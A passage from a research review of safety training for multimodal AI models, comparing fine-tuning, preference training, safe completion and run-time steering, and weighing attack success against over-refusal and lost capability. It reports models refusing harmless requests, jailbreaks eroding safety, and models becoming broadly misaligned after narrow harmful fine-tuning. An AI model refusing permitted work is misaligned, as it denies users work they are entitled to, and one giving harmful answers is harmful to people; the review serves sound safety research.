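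General benchmarks such as MMBench detect lost capability, because their questions have a single correct answer. Over-refusal tests such as XSTest and MOSSBench detect refusals of harmless requests. A drop in the usefulness of answers is harder to measure, because a person or a judge model has to rate each one.

A study can find no loss of general ability and severe over-refusal in the same model because general benchmarks and over-refusal tests contain different requests. If 1% of a benchmark's questions looked alarming and the model refused all of them, its score would fall by at most one percentage point. The same model would fail completely on a test where every request looks alarming. This happened to LLaVA-7B after training on VLGuard alone. Multiple-choice questions also don't reveal evasiveness, because the model only has to choose a letter.

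Even studies that measure losses in capability and helpfulness separately may use small samples. Han's reported rise in over-refusal amounts to about three more refusals per training run, and the study checked general ability on only 300 MMBench questions.

### The 2024 comparison of tuning schemes

Lee and colleagues compared several ways of adding safety to models that are now old. They started with Llama-2-Chat 7B and gave it LLaVA's visual training on the screened data described earlier. They added VLGuard through joint or sequential training, which correspond to the mixed and post-hoc tuning above.

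The DPO experiments used Tulu-2 7B instead of Llama-2-Chat. The two models have the same architecture, but Llama-2-Chat had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have made the effect of further preference training hard to isolate. The multimodal version of Tulu-2 was trained on either text-only preferences from Safe RLHF or image-text preferences from SPA-VL.

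All results in the table are percentages. The first two numeric columns are average attack success rates, as judged by Llama-Guard 3. The third is the share of harmless XSTest requests refused, and the last three are accuracy on general tests.

| Model and safety training | Text attacks | Image-text attacks | Harmless refused | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, before visual training | 10.4 | – | 68.0 | – | – | – |
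| Multimodal Llama-2, none | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| VLGuard, joint | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| VLGuard, sequential | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 |
| Multimodal Tulu-2, none | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 | 66.3 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| DPO, text-only preferences | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| DPO, SPA-VL | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 65.3 | 50.2 | 66.4 |

Joint training barely reduced general ability or increased over-refusal, but it did little against text attacks. The 3.1% average for image-text attacks also overstates the model's safety, because the larger tests dominate the average. On SIUO's combinations of harmless-looking images and text, the jointly trained model still gave unsafe answers 39.5% of the time.

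Sequential training stopped nearly all attacks but made the model refuse almost three-quarters of the harmless XSTest requests. Llama-2-Chat had refused 68.0% of them before visual training, so the extra stage may have mostly restored the base model's tendency to refuse. But that baseline is uncertain, because Zong and colleagues' figures imply a refusal rate of only 31.6% for the same model. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B, the sequentially trained model refused 92.8% of harmless requests, far more than the 27.3% that Vicuna itself refused.

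Lee and colleagues report that sequential training also cut the average general score from 64.3% to 42.3%, and suggest that the model forgot some of its visual training. But nearly all of the drop comes from MME, which asks yes-or-no questions. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model's score of 2% almost certainly means it rarely gave an answer the scorer could recognize. Training on VLGuard's long answers and refusals could easily have caused this. The losses of 5.2 points on MMBench and 2.8 on SEED-Bench are better estimates of how much ability the model lost.

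The sequential run is also close to a worst case. Lee and colleagues describe it as a separate stage of training on VLGuard and don't mention including ordinary samples. In Zong and colleagues' study, including such samples prevented most of the over-refusal.

DPO on text-only preferences had little effect on over-refusal or general scores, but it barely reduced the success rate of image-text attacks. DPO on SPA-VL preferences reduced that rate to 14.0%, but the over-refusal rate was 42.0% and the MME score fell by 13 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that preference training harms visual ability less than safety SFT but also protects less. The comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT, which apparently used no ordinary data, and the base models differed. DPO took about 18 hours, compared with one hour for safety SFT.

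### Do the two training goals conflict?

Lee and colleagues think joint training left the model vulnerable to text attacks because safety tuning and visual training change a model in conflicting ways. To test this, they trained the multimodal Llama-2 further on either VLGuard or WildVision, a collection of chats about images. They gave both models harmful text requests and compared their internal states with those of the starting model. The WildVision model's states stayed close to the original, while the VLGuard model's diverged, with a cosine similarity of nearly 0.7 in the higher layers.

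This is weak evidence of a conflict. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should process them differently from one that answers them, and there is no reason to expect more chat training to change that. The measurement doesn't rule out that one model can learn both tasks.

Dilution may be a simpler explanation for the result of joint training. VLGuard is only a tiny part of the combined data, and all of its pairs include images, so the model gets no examples of refusing a text-only request. Training on the same pairs separately did teach it to refuse text attacks. Zong and colleagues also found that joint training greatly reduced harmful answers to text requests, though on different tests.

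The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to train two models separately and average their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}},$$

where $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ are the weights of the sequentially tuned model and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ those of the model trained on WildVision. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the merged model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on image-text requests, about the same as the safety-tuned model. Its average general score was 61.6%, up from 42.3%. Most of that gain must come from MME, since the safety-tuned model had lost only a few points on the other two tests.

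Lee and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using a score that combines attack success with general accuracy but leaves out over-refusal, and they chose it on the same tests they used to report the results. Results were less favorable in the repeat with Vicuna. Merging reduced refusals of harmless requests from 92.8% to 31.1%, but the merged model's general score was only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% for the multimodal Vicuna without safety tuning.

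No study appears to have repeated the whole comparison on newer models. *ContraSafe-VL* comes closest by reporting safety after SFT and again after the later DPO stage, but it doesn't compare joint with sequential training. SFT alone accounted for about three-fifths of Qwen2-VL-7B's safety gain, but it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's safety score from 92.0% to 90.5%, before DPO raised it. A newer model that is already fairly safe may therefore gain little from SFT on safe answers.

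### Over-refusal in newer models

XSTest has no images, so it can't test whether a model uses a picture to recognize that an alarming request is harmless. Suppose a user sends a screenshot of a video game and asks how to kill the guard by the door. The text sounds violent, but the screenshot shows that the guard isn't real. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes 296 requests of this kind. Some use idioms, technical jargon or negation that a model could misread. Others involve fiction, or resemble forbidden requests only in their form.

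The benchmark also has a safety section, in which each prompt pairs an image and a text that look harmless separately but together call for a dangerous answer. GPT-5-Nano judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of a sample from the over-refusal section. The table shows results for six of the 16 models, in percent.

| Model | Dangerous requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
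|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 58.9 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.9 | 84.5 |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2 | 90.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.9 | 84.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B was the safest model but also refused harmless requests most often, answering only 29.5% of those that resembled forbidden ones. Its reasoning version answered many more harmless requests but handled fewer dangerous ones safely.

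These results are only weak evidence for the clear trade-off that Liu and colleagues see in them. Across all 16 models, the correlation between the two scores is only about −0.3, and it becomes slightly positive without the two non-reasoning Qwen3-VL models. Gemini 3 Pro came second in safety and answered more of the harmless requests than any other model, so a high safety score doesn't require heavy over-refusal.

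Gemini 3 Pro's results also show how much a score depends on the test. According to Liu and colleagues, the model scored exceptionally high on standard safety benchmarks in Google's safety report, but it handled a third of the dangerous requests in Liu and colleagues' test badly.

To see whether the images themselves cause refusals, Liu and colleagues rewrote each request and the relevant details of its picture as a single sentence. Twelve models answered a smaller share of harmless requests when the details came in an image, by 1 to 13.5 percentage points. The gap given for a thirteenth, LLaVA-1.5-7B, can't be right, because it implies a text-only score above 100%. Poor perception may explain some of the difference, since a model has to find the harmless context in a picture, while the sentence states it outright.

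In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar caution in larger models. They tested 13 models on MOSSBench and singled out GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL for refusing pictures of socially sensitive but acceptable content. Both were among the safest models on five other tests. The tested models often refused harmless requests about cooking or science when the pictures showed kitchen utensils or medical instruments.

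### How small changes to an image affect refusals

A harmless request can also be about an image that contains something harmful. A user who can't read a sign in a photograph may ask for a description without knowing that the sign is a threat. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested a simplified version of this situation by writing harmful instructions as text in images and giving the models only the prompt "Describe the image." For comparison, they made harmless versions by replacing the harmful words, so a question about a bomb might become one about a cake.

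The test has 1,200 harmful instructions in 12 categories and 1,200 harmless versions. Each also appears in five altered forms: with a photographic background, with a noisy background, rotated, in a smaller font, and translated. The text stays readable, so a model that responds to its meaning should behave the same way each time.

Most of the 18 models described nearly all of the harmless images, but their refusal rates on the harmful ones varied widely. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful images and GPT-5 only 2.8%. Llama-4-Scout refused 70.3%, and also refused 12.7% of the harmless images, mostly because it tried to follow the written instruction instead of describing the picture. Refusal rates didn't follow model size, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the rates depend on each developer's safety policy.

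Models that refused often were also less consistent. The refusal rates of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version varied by more than 25 percentage points between alterations. Adding a noisy background without changing the words raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70% to 82%. Rates for the Gemini and GPT-5 families changed by less than 5 points on average.

This pattern may be partly arithmetic, since a model that refuses 3% of requests can't refuse much less often. But noise shouldn't make a model refuse more often, and neither should the blank pictures discussed earlier.

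Translation had a larger effect than most changes to the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B described 80% of harmful images without refusing, but 61% when the text was in Chinese. A developer who measures over-refusal on one set of clean images with English text could therefore underestimate it considerably.

### Safe completion instead of refusal

In safe completion, a model gives the harmless part of an answer and leaves out the part that could cause harm, instead of either answering in full or refusing. Yuan and colleagues developed a way to train this behavior and used it for GPT-5.

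OpenAI was concerned that refusal training teaches a model to judge a request by its apparent intent. Its earlier model o3 gave detailed calculations for igniting a firework composition from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the first wording, but it referred the user to professional standards and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

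The training begins with SFT on examples in which the model reasons about a written safety policy and then chooses one of three responses. It can answer fully, give only general guidance, or decline with a brief reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $s$ measures how well the answer follows the safety policy and $h$ how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer.

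Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and general guidance has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the guidance. Methods such as SAFE-PRO add a penalty for unnecessary refusals, but this reward doesn't need one because an unhelpful answer already scores poorly.

A weakness of the product is that it discourages minor violations much less than serious ones. For example, a very helpful answer that breaks the policy slightly, with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.7$, gets a reward of 0.7, which is more than the guidance gets.

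### OpenAI's controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. They tested both versions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers to each. More than half of the prompts concerned illegal activity, and the rest concerned topics such as sexual content, hate and private data.

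Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left safety about the same on plainly harmless or malicious prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a plain refusal the lowest score and safety advice the next lowest.

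The human evaluation doesn't depend on that scale. Reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%. The rest were ties.

The unsafe answers that remained were also less severe. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion model. Yuan and colleagues mention only one decline in safety, a small one on malicious prompts about illegal activity, and they think the additional failures were mostly minor. Minor failures are to be expected from a reward that allows slight violations in exchange for helpfulness.

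### Does safe completion carry over to images?

DUAL-Bench measures safe completion directly. A response counts as safe completion if the model describes the image, warns about the harmful text and doesn't repeat it. The table shows results, in percent, for seven of the 18 models.

| Model | Harmful images refused | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
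| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 70.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4 | 0.2 |

GPT-5-Nano had the highest rate of safe completion, and the GPT-5 family averaged 7.9%. Ren and colleagues conclude that current models either refuse too much or answer unsafely. At first sight, the low average suggests that OpenAI's training hardly works on images.

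But the two studies define a good answer differently. Under OpenAI's revised policy on illegal activity, an answer is unsafe if it makes harm materially easier. Reading out a harmful question usually doesn't, so a full description may receive the highest reward in OpenAI's training. DUAL-Bench counts the same description as a failure because it spreads the harmful text. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a user may have a good reason to want the words, for example to help someone whose picture expresses thoughts of self-harm. GPT-5's low rate of safe completion is therefore weak evidence of whether it gives dangerous help. Refusals fell from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, as one would expect from a move away from refusal training, although the models differ in many other ways.

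The refusal rates in the table appear to include safe completions, since DUAL-Bench's human baseline scores 100% on both measures. If the models were scored the same way, nearly all of GPT-5-Nano's refusals were partial answers of the kind the benchmark is meant to encourage, while almost all of GPT-4.1's were plain refusals.

GPT-5-Nano's safe completions were also the least stable when the images changed, so the model may have learned how to write such answers better than when to give them. Ren and colleagues suggest training on preference pairs in which the safe completion is the chosen answer, but they haven't tested this.

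## What happens when the model or the rules change after release?

If developers train a safety policy into a model's weights, they have to train the model again to change the policy, and later training for any purpose can damage it. In one 2026 study, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on harmful remarks about faces, and its misalignment score on unrelated questions about images rose from about 1 to 71 out of 100. The better of two repairs lowered the score to 41. In another study, fine-tuning on harmless audio data alone weakened refusals. Developers can instead steer the model's activations or add safety instructions to its prompt without changing the weights. These methods are easier to revise and made several models much safer in tests, but they rely largely on the model's existing ability to recognize harm and work only while the operator uses them.

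### One policy for every user

A user might send a photograph of some pills and ask how many would be dangerous. Staff on a poison helpline need the number at once, while a homework app for children should direct the user to an adult or an emergency service. A model with a single policy trained into its weights will treat both requests the same way unless it has also learned to adjust to where it is deployed.

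*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that what counts as "harm" depends on whom you ask, and that most users have little influence over how developers design these systems. Training on a safety dataset applies one definition of harm to every user. VLGuard's refusals, for example, follow GPT-4V's interpretation of OpenAI's usage policy.

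To change the rules, a developer has to write new examples, retrain the model and repeat the tests for over-refusal and lost ability. LoRA makes this easier because a developer can keep a separate adapter for each policy and load the right one, but each adapter still needs its own data and tests. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Context Injection* that safety training may not keep pace with new jailbreaks.

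A safety-tuned model can refuse requests without a second model to check them or a long instruction in every prompt, so operators don't have to remember to switch on a separate safeguard. This matters most for open models, whose developers don't control how other people run them. However, those people can also train the model further, and even ordinary training can weaken refusals, as has happened with visual instruction tuning.

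### Later training on harmful data

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one narrow area starts giving harmful answers in others. Earlier researchers had found it in text models, for example after training on insecure code. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 pairs of face photographs and questions, with answers that repeated racial stereotypes.

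They then asked the model 250 general questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions, none of them from the training data. They sampled three answers to each question and had a judge model rate how misaligned each answer was, from 0 to 100. They counted only the worst of the three.

Before this training, the model scored 1.37 on the questions with images. After training with LoRA at rank 128, it scored 70.71 on those questions and 41.19 on the text-only ones. The rank sets the size of the matrices that LoRA adds, so a higher rank means more trainable weights. At rank 8, the smallest tested, the model scored 39.12 with images but only 1.19 without, so a developer who checked it with text alone would have concluded that it was fine.

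The two tests used different questions, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of images alone. All the harmful training examples also came with photographs, and many everyday photographs show people, so the image test was probably closer to the training data. Counting the worst of three answers raises the scores too, although Gulati and Raval found the same trends when they averaged the three.

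A small share of harmful data was enough to cause substantial damage. When only 10% of the examples were harmful, the model scored 39.12 on the image questions. With the full amount of harmful data, the score was slightly less than double that. But Gulati and Raval report the same result, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the rank-8 model trained only on harmful data. Two different experiments are unlikely to match to the second decimal place in both the score and its margin of error, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

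### How far do repairs go?

Gulati and Raval tried two repairs on the rank-128 model. For the first, they assumed that the developer doesn't know what the harmful data contained, and fine-tuned the model again on about 2,000 safe BeaverTails-V examples about an unrelated subject. This lowered the score from 70.71 to 40.79, still far above the model's original 1.37.

The second repair was activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. At a chosen layer, the researchers calculated the average difference $c$ between the damaged model's activations and the original model's, and subtracted a multiple of it:

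$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha c,$$

where $h$ is the damaged model's activation and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. At layer 20, with $\alpha = 1.7$, the score fell to 50.36. The same strength at layer 25 left it at 69.09, almost as high as without any repair. Gulati and Raval think the stronger correction made the answers less coherent there.

Calculating $c$ requires the original model. A developer who still has that model could go back to using it, so this form of steering is useful mainly when the later training added something worth keeping, such as a new skill. Gulati and Raval did not test whether steering preserves such skills.

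They are hopeful about more precise repairs because the damage seems to occupy a small part of the activation space. Ten directions account for 60% to 70% of the variation in the damaged model's activations. However, they analysed those activations directly, not how they differ from the original model's. An undamaged model's activations could be just as concentrated, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the damage.

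Many released models go through several rounds of fine-tuning as developers add skills or update the rules. Gulati and Raval tested one harmful round, followed in one experiment by a single round of repair. They leave the question of whether damage adds up over several rounds to later work, and the same question applies when a developer repeatedly updates a safety policy.

### Harmless audio data can also weaken refusals

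Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied a more ordinary case, in which a well-meaning user adapts a model to a new task. They fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions with answers, then tested them on AdvBench requests in synthetic speech. They chose the training recordings at random in some runs, and in others chose those most or least similar to harmful requests, according to the internal representations of several encoders.

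The table shows attack success rates in percent. Each range covers the results of training on 25%, 50% and 75% of the recordings. In the last two columns, the ranges also cover different measures of similarity.

| Model | Before | Random recordings | Most similar to harmful requests | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 2.88–32.69 | 1.54–87.12 | 0.19–21.54 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85–24.62 | 2.88–32.12 | 1.35–5.96 |
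| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19–12.31 | 2.50–37.69 | 1.73–10.77 |

Training on random recordings made the models less safe in eight of nine runs. The 87.12% for Kimi-Audio is an extreme case. On a second set of harmful requests, the same version of the model gave harmful answers 26.30% of the time, up from 14.16% before training. The rates also vary so much with the amount of data that no single figure reliably estimates the risk.

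The type of similarity that reduced safety most varied by model. Kimi-Audio lost the most safety after training on recordings whose words were close in meaning to harmful requests. Training on recordings that only sounded similar made Audio Flamingo 3 safer, lowering its rate to about 3%, but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to about 23% in two of three runs. Roh and colleagues attribute this to differences in how each model encodes sound. All three use Whisper-family encoders, so the main differences are in how they process the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. For instance, Audio Flamingo 3 compresses that output, while Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on almost unchanged.

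The finding about sound is less certain than the finding about meaning because all the harmful test requests came from a single speech synthesizer. Recordings that "sounded similar" may only have had a similar synthetic voice.

Tests on text can't predict these effects. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on a quarter of the recordings, chosen for similar meaning, its attack success rate rose to 20.19%. When they used transcripts of the same recordings, the rate fell to 2.12%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts did more damage, with a rate of 16.35% compared with 9.42% for the audio.

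### Why do the models stop refusing, and what prevents it?

The encoders stayed frozen during training, so the damage must come from changes in the later parts of the model. Roh and colleagues measured how strongly the activations pointed in the refusal direction, which they calculated from requests the original model refused and requests it answered. This signal collapsed in roughly the last third of the layers after audio training. They conclude that the models still recognize harmful requests but no longer act on that recognition.

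A frozen encoder is only weak evidence for that conclusion, because it shows that the model receives the same sound features as before, not that the language model still understands them as harmful. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also uncertain, because the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests. There is better evidence from one of the defenses, a system prompt telling the damaged models to refuse harmful requests, which reduced attack success on AdvBench to nearly zero. The prompt would be unlikely to work so well if the models could no longer recognize harm, unless they had begun to refuse harmless requests too.

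Roh and colleagues say they tested the system prompt on the most damaged version of each model, but for two of the three models, other versions had higher AdvBench rates. For example, the Audio Flamingo 3 version they chose had a rate of 24.42%, while another reached 32.12%.

Their other defense is to train only on the recordings least similar to harmful requests. This made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before in every run, but Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe on AdvBench in every run. Training on data that includes step-by-step reasoning also seemed to help. Two of the models then lost less safety on AdvBench and did better than before on the second test. They sometimes began to comply with a request and then corrected themselves as they reasoned.

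### Activation steering with directions learned from text

If fine-tuning can damage a model's refusals without removing its ability to recognize harm, one alternative is to strengthen the refusal signal at run time. D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, does this without training or images of harmful content. It starts from their refusal direction $\hat{d}$, which they calculate from text prompts alone.

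Because images in general tend to push activations toward refusal, MARS first estimates what all images have in common by averaging the activations for randomly colored pictures, and subtracts this average $\mu$ from the activation $h$ for the user's request, giving $h_c = h - \mu$. It then calculates

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\langle h_c, \hat{d}\,\rangle\right)\hat{d}, \qquad \bar{h} = h + \frac{r}{\|s\| + \epsilon}\, s.$$

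The product $\langle h_c, \hat{d}\,\rangle$ measures how far the corrected activation points toward refusal. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the method leaves the activation unchanged if it points away from refusal. Otherwise the method moves it toward refusal by $r$, the distance from $h_c$ to whichever is closer, the average activation for accepted text prompts or the average for refused ones. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

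For example, suppose the product is 2 and the reference points are at distances of 3 and 5. Then $r$ is 3, and the activation moves 3 units toward refusal. If the product were 0.1 and the distances were the same, the activation would still move almost exactly 3 units. The gate is therefore effectively either on or off, and a request that barely triggers it gets about as strong a push as a plainly harmful one.

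The method also intervenes at a single layer, chosen by how well it separates safe from unsafe text. Both this choice and the correction for images matter. Without the correction, Molmo2, an open model for images and video, refused 99.2% of safe images.

D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with SASA, which trains a classifier on a model's activations and gives a fixed refusal whenever the classifier detects harm. Unlike MARS, SASA learns from multimodal safety data. The table shows the percentage of safe and unsafe pictures that the models refused to describe, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images.

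| Model | Unsafe refused, untreated | Unsafe refused, MARS | Unsafe refused, SASA | Safe refused, MARS | Safe refused, SASA | MMMU, untreated | MMMU, MARS | MMMU, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 90.0 | 1.3 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 64.2 | 7.3 | 15.2 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 60.2 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 41.3 |
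| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 20.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 13.7 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 30.8 |

MARS made all five models refuse more unsafe pictures, and three of them refused more with MARS than with SASA. InternVL3.5 also refused 10.3% of the safe pictures, a clear drawback given that untreated models refused at most 0.5%. General ability stayed the same on four models but fell by 12.6 points on Qwen3.5, which D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. A loss that large on ordinary exam questions would rule out MARS for many uses of Qwen3.5.

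These results don't show whether MARS is better than safety fine-tuning, because SASA adds a classifier and leaves the model unchanged. Refusing to describe an unsafe picture is also not always desirable.

### Adjusting the push to the risk

A steering method can also steer more strongly when the estimated danger is greater. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) first studied why models miss dangers in pictures. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B pictures of weapons and of ordinary objects, such as chairs, and asked, "How can I make the item in the image?" The model paid little attention to the object in either case, and its activations for safe and unsafe pictures were hard to tell apart. Adding a one-line description of the picture to the prompt increased attention to the object and made the activations easier to separate.

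Their method, MoRAS, uses such a description to estimate the risk of each request. The model first describes the picture briefly. It then receives the request together with the description and a safety instruction, and begins an answer. MoRAS compares the predictions for the first three tokens with those in typical refusals. The similarity $S$ gives a risk score

$$r = \sigma\left(\alpha(S - S_b)\right),$$

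where $S_b$ is the average similarity for a set of about 100 reference requests and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the score rises around it. Finally, the model answers the original request, without the added description or instruction, while MoRAS changes the activations for the first three tokens:

$$\tilde{h} = h + r\,(\mu_p - h),$$

where $\mu_p$ is the average activation in a refusal at that position. With a risk score of 0, nothing changes. At 0.5, the activation moves halfway to the average refusal, and at 1 it is the average refusal. A harmless request should therefore get almost the same answer as before.

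The table compares MoRAS with three other run-time methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Like MoRAS, AutoSteer steers activations, but it requires training a component first. The middle columns show attack success rates, and the last column shows the MM-Vet score, where higher is better. The JOOD attack uses distorted or combined pictures.

| Method | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JOOD | Adversarially altered images | MM-Vet |
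|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 59.3 | 40.1 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 30.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 32.4 | 52.0 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| ECSO | 23.4 | 37.4 | 15.9 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| AutoSteer | 8.3 | 55.0 | 37.6 | 18.7 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| MoRAS | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 14.3 | 30.5 |

AutoSteer worked well on SPA-VL but barely helped on FigStep or MM-SafetyBench, whereas MoRAS reduced all five rates substantially. MoRAS was weakest on adversarially altered images, which adversary-aware DPO trains models to resist. On three newer or different models, the MM-Vet score fell by 0.3 to 2.0 points. Park and colleagues left safety-tuned models out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether a developer should steer or fine-tune. In the *Omni-SafetyBench* tests, however, image-text safety tuning protected models better than ECSO did.

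### Steering models that take several kinds of input

The right amount of steering is harder to find for models that combine text, images, audio and video. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests between two kinds of input. For example, they replaced the key word in the text with "the thing in the image" and wrote that word in a picture. Qwen2.5-Omni refused well over 90% of the requests when they used one kind of input, but only about 75% when they combined text with an image or a video. The refusal direction changed somewhat for these combined requests, but the bigger change was in the strength of the signal, which fell to between 45% and 72% of its strength for text.

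Steering with a fixed strength could restore the signal. Strong steering raised refusals of harmful combined requests from 78.9% to 99.8%, but it cut acceptance of harmless requests from 95.2% to 46.2%. With steering one-fifth as strong, the model refused 92.4% of the harmful requests and still accepted 93.7% of the harmless ones.

OmniSteer trains a small network at each chosen layer to set the steering strength for each request. The networks learn to move harmful requests toward refusal and harmless ones away from it, with a penalty for steering more strongly than necessary. The model's own weights stay fixed. Across three models and eight datasets, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%, and accuracy on OmniBench, a general test, changed by about 2 points or less.

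Steering had some failures that don't show in the averages. Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 85.7% of harmless text requests from BeaverTails before steering and 77.2% afterwards. After steering, MiniCPM-o-2.6 still refused only 40.9% of harmful requests in one test that combined three kinds of input, and in another its refusal rate fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also leave the weak fixed push out of their main comparison, although it had worked well in the earlier experiment, so it is unclear how much the trained networks add.

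### Safety instructions in the prompt

The simplest way to change a policy after release is to write it into the prompt. An operator can do this in minutes, even for a commercial model whose weights and activations they can't access. In Wang and colleagues' tests, placing reminders to behave safely before and after each request raised the average refusal rate from 69.9% to 85.2%. But it also lowered OmniBench accuracy by an average of 8 points, far more than steering did.

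Park and colleagues' experiment with pictures of objects helps explain such losses. A safety instruction alone made LLaVA's predictions more like refusals for both chairs and weapons, because the model made too little use of the picture to tell them apart. Its predictions for the two groups differed clearly only when the prompt also described the picture. Han's safety prompt had likewise led to many refusals of harmless requests.

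A prompt can also carry information about the particular request. In the method that Xu and colleagues propose for text models, a separate checker reads each request before the main model does. It either blocks the request or adds a short report on the possible risks to the start of it. One version of the checker makes a single quick pass. The other is an agent that can use several tools to break a long or disguised request into parts and look for hidden intent.

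Xu and colleagues report that both versions reduced attack success and toxicity on four models under five kinds of jailbreak. The quick version adds less delay, while the agent version does better when the harmful intent is disguised or spread over a long text. A multimodal version would need a checker that can process the image, because a question such as "How do I make this at home?" looks harmless without it.

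### Can these methods add an understanding of harm?

One objection to run-time methods is that they can strengthen a model's response to danger but can't teach it what is dangerous. If a model doesn't know that a heater can set a wet shirt on fire, a request to dry the shirt that way gives steering no signal to strengthen. D'Incà and colleagues accept a version of this objection, since MARS assumes that the language model already has a refusal direction and may work less well if that direction is weak.

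A model that rarely refuses may still have the knowledge it needs to refuse. Molmo2 refused 0.2% of unsafe pictures on its own and 68.1% with MARS, so it must already have had a usable signal.

Results on video are more mixed. For harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions, MARS raised InternVL3.5's refusal rate only from 4.7% to 11.9%, while the trained classifier in SASA reached 76.9%. That classifier reads the model's own activations, so unless it was simply refusing most videos, the activations contained information about the danger that a direction learned from text failed to pick up. On Qwen3-VL, MARS did better, reaching 88.2% compared with 40.3% for SASA. Training data therefore does not guarantee better results, though it can reveal signals that text alone does not.

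The objection is stronger for dangers that arise only from a combination of image and text. Fine-tuning seems to improve a model's judgment in these cases, as training on the MIS dataset did on MSSBench's paired images. Neither MARS nor MoRAS has a comparable result on such pairs in its main tests. The objection doesn't apply to an outside checker that understands the danger better than the main model does, but the operator then has to run and maintain a second model.

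### Training once and setting the policy later

Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a model to follow whatever safety policy it receives at run time. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes this for text models. The operator writes the policy in ordinary language in the system prompt. The training data includes many such policies, and whether an answer counts as good depends on the policy that comes with it.

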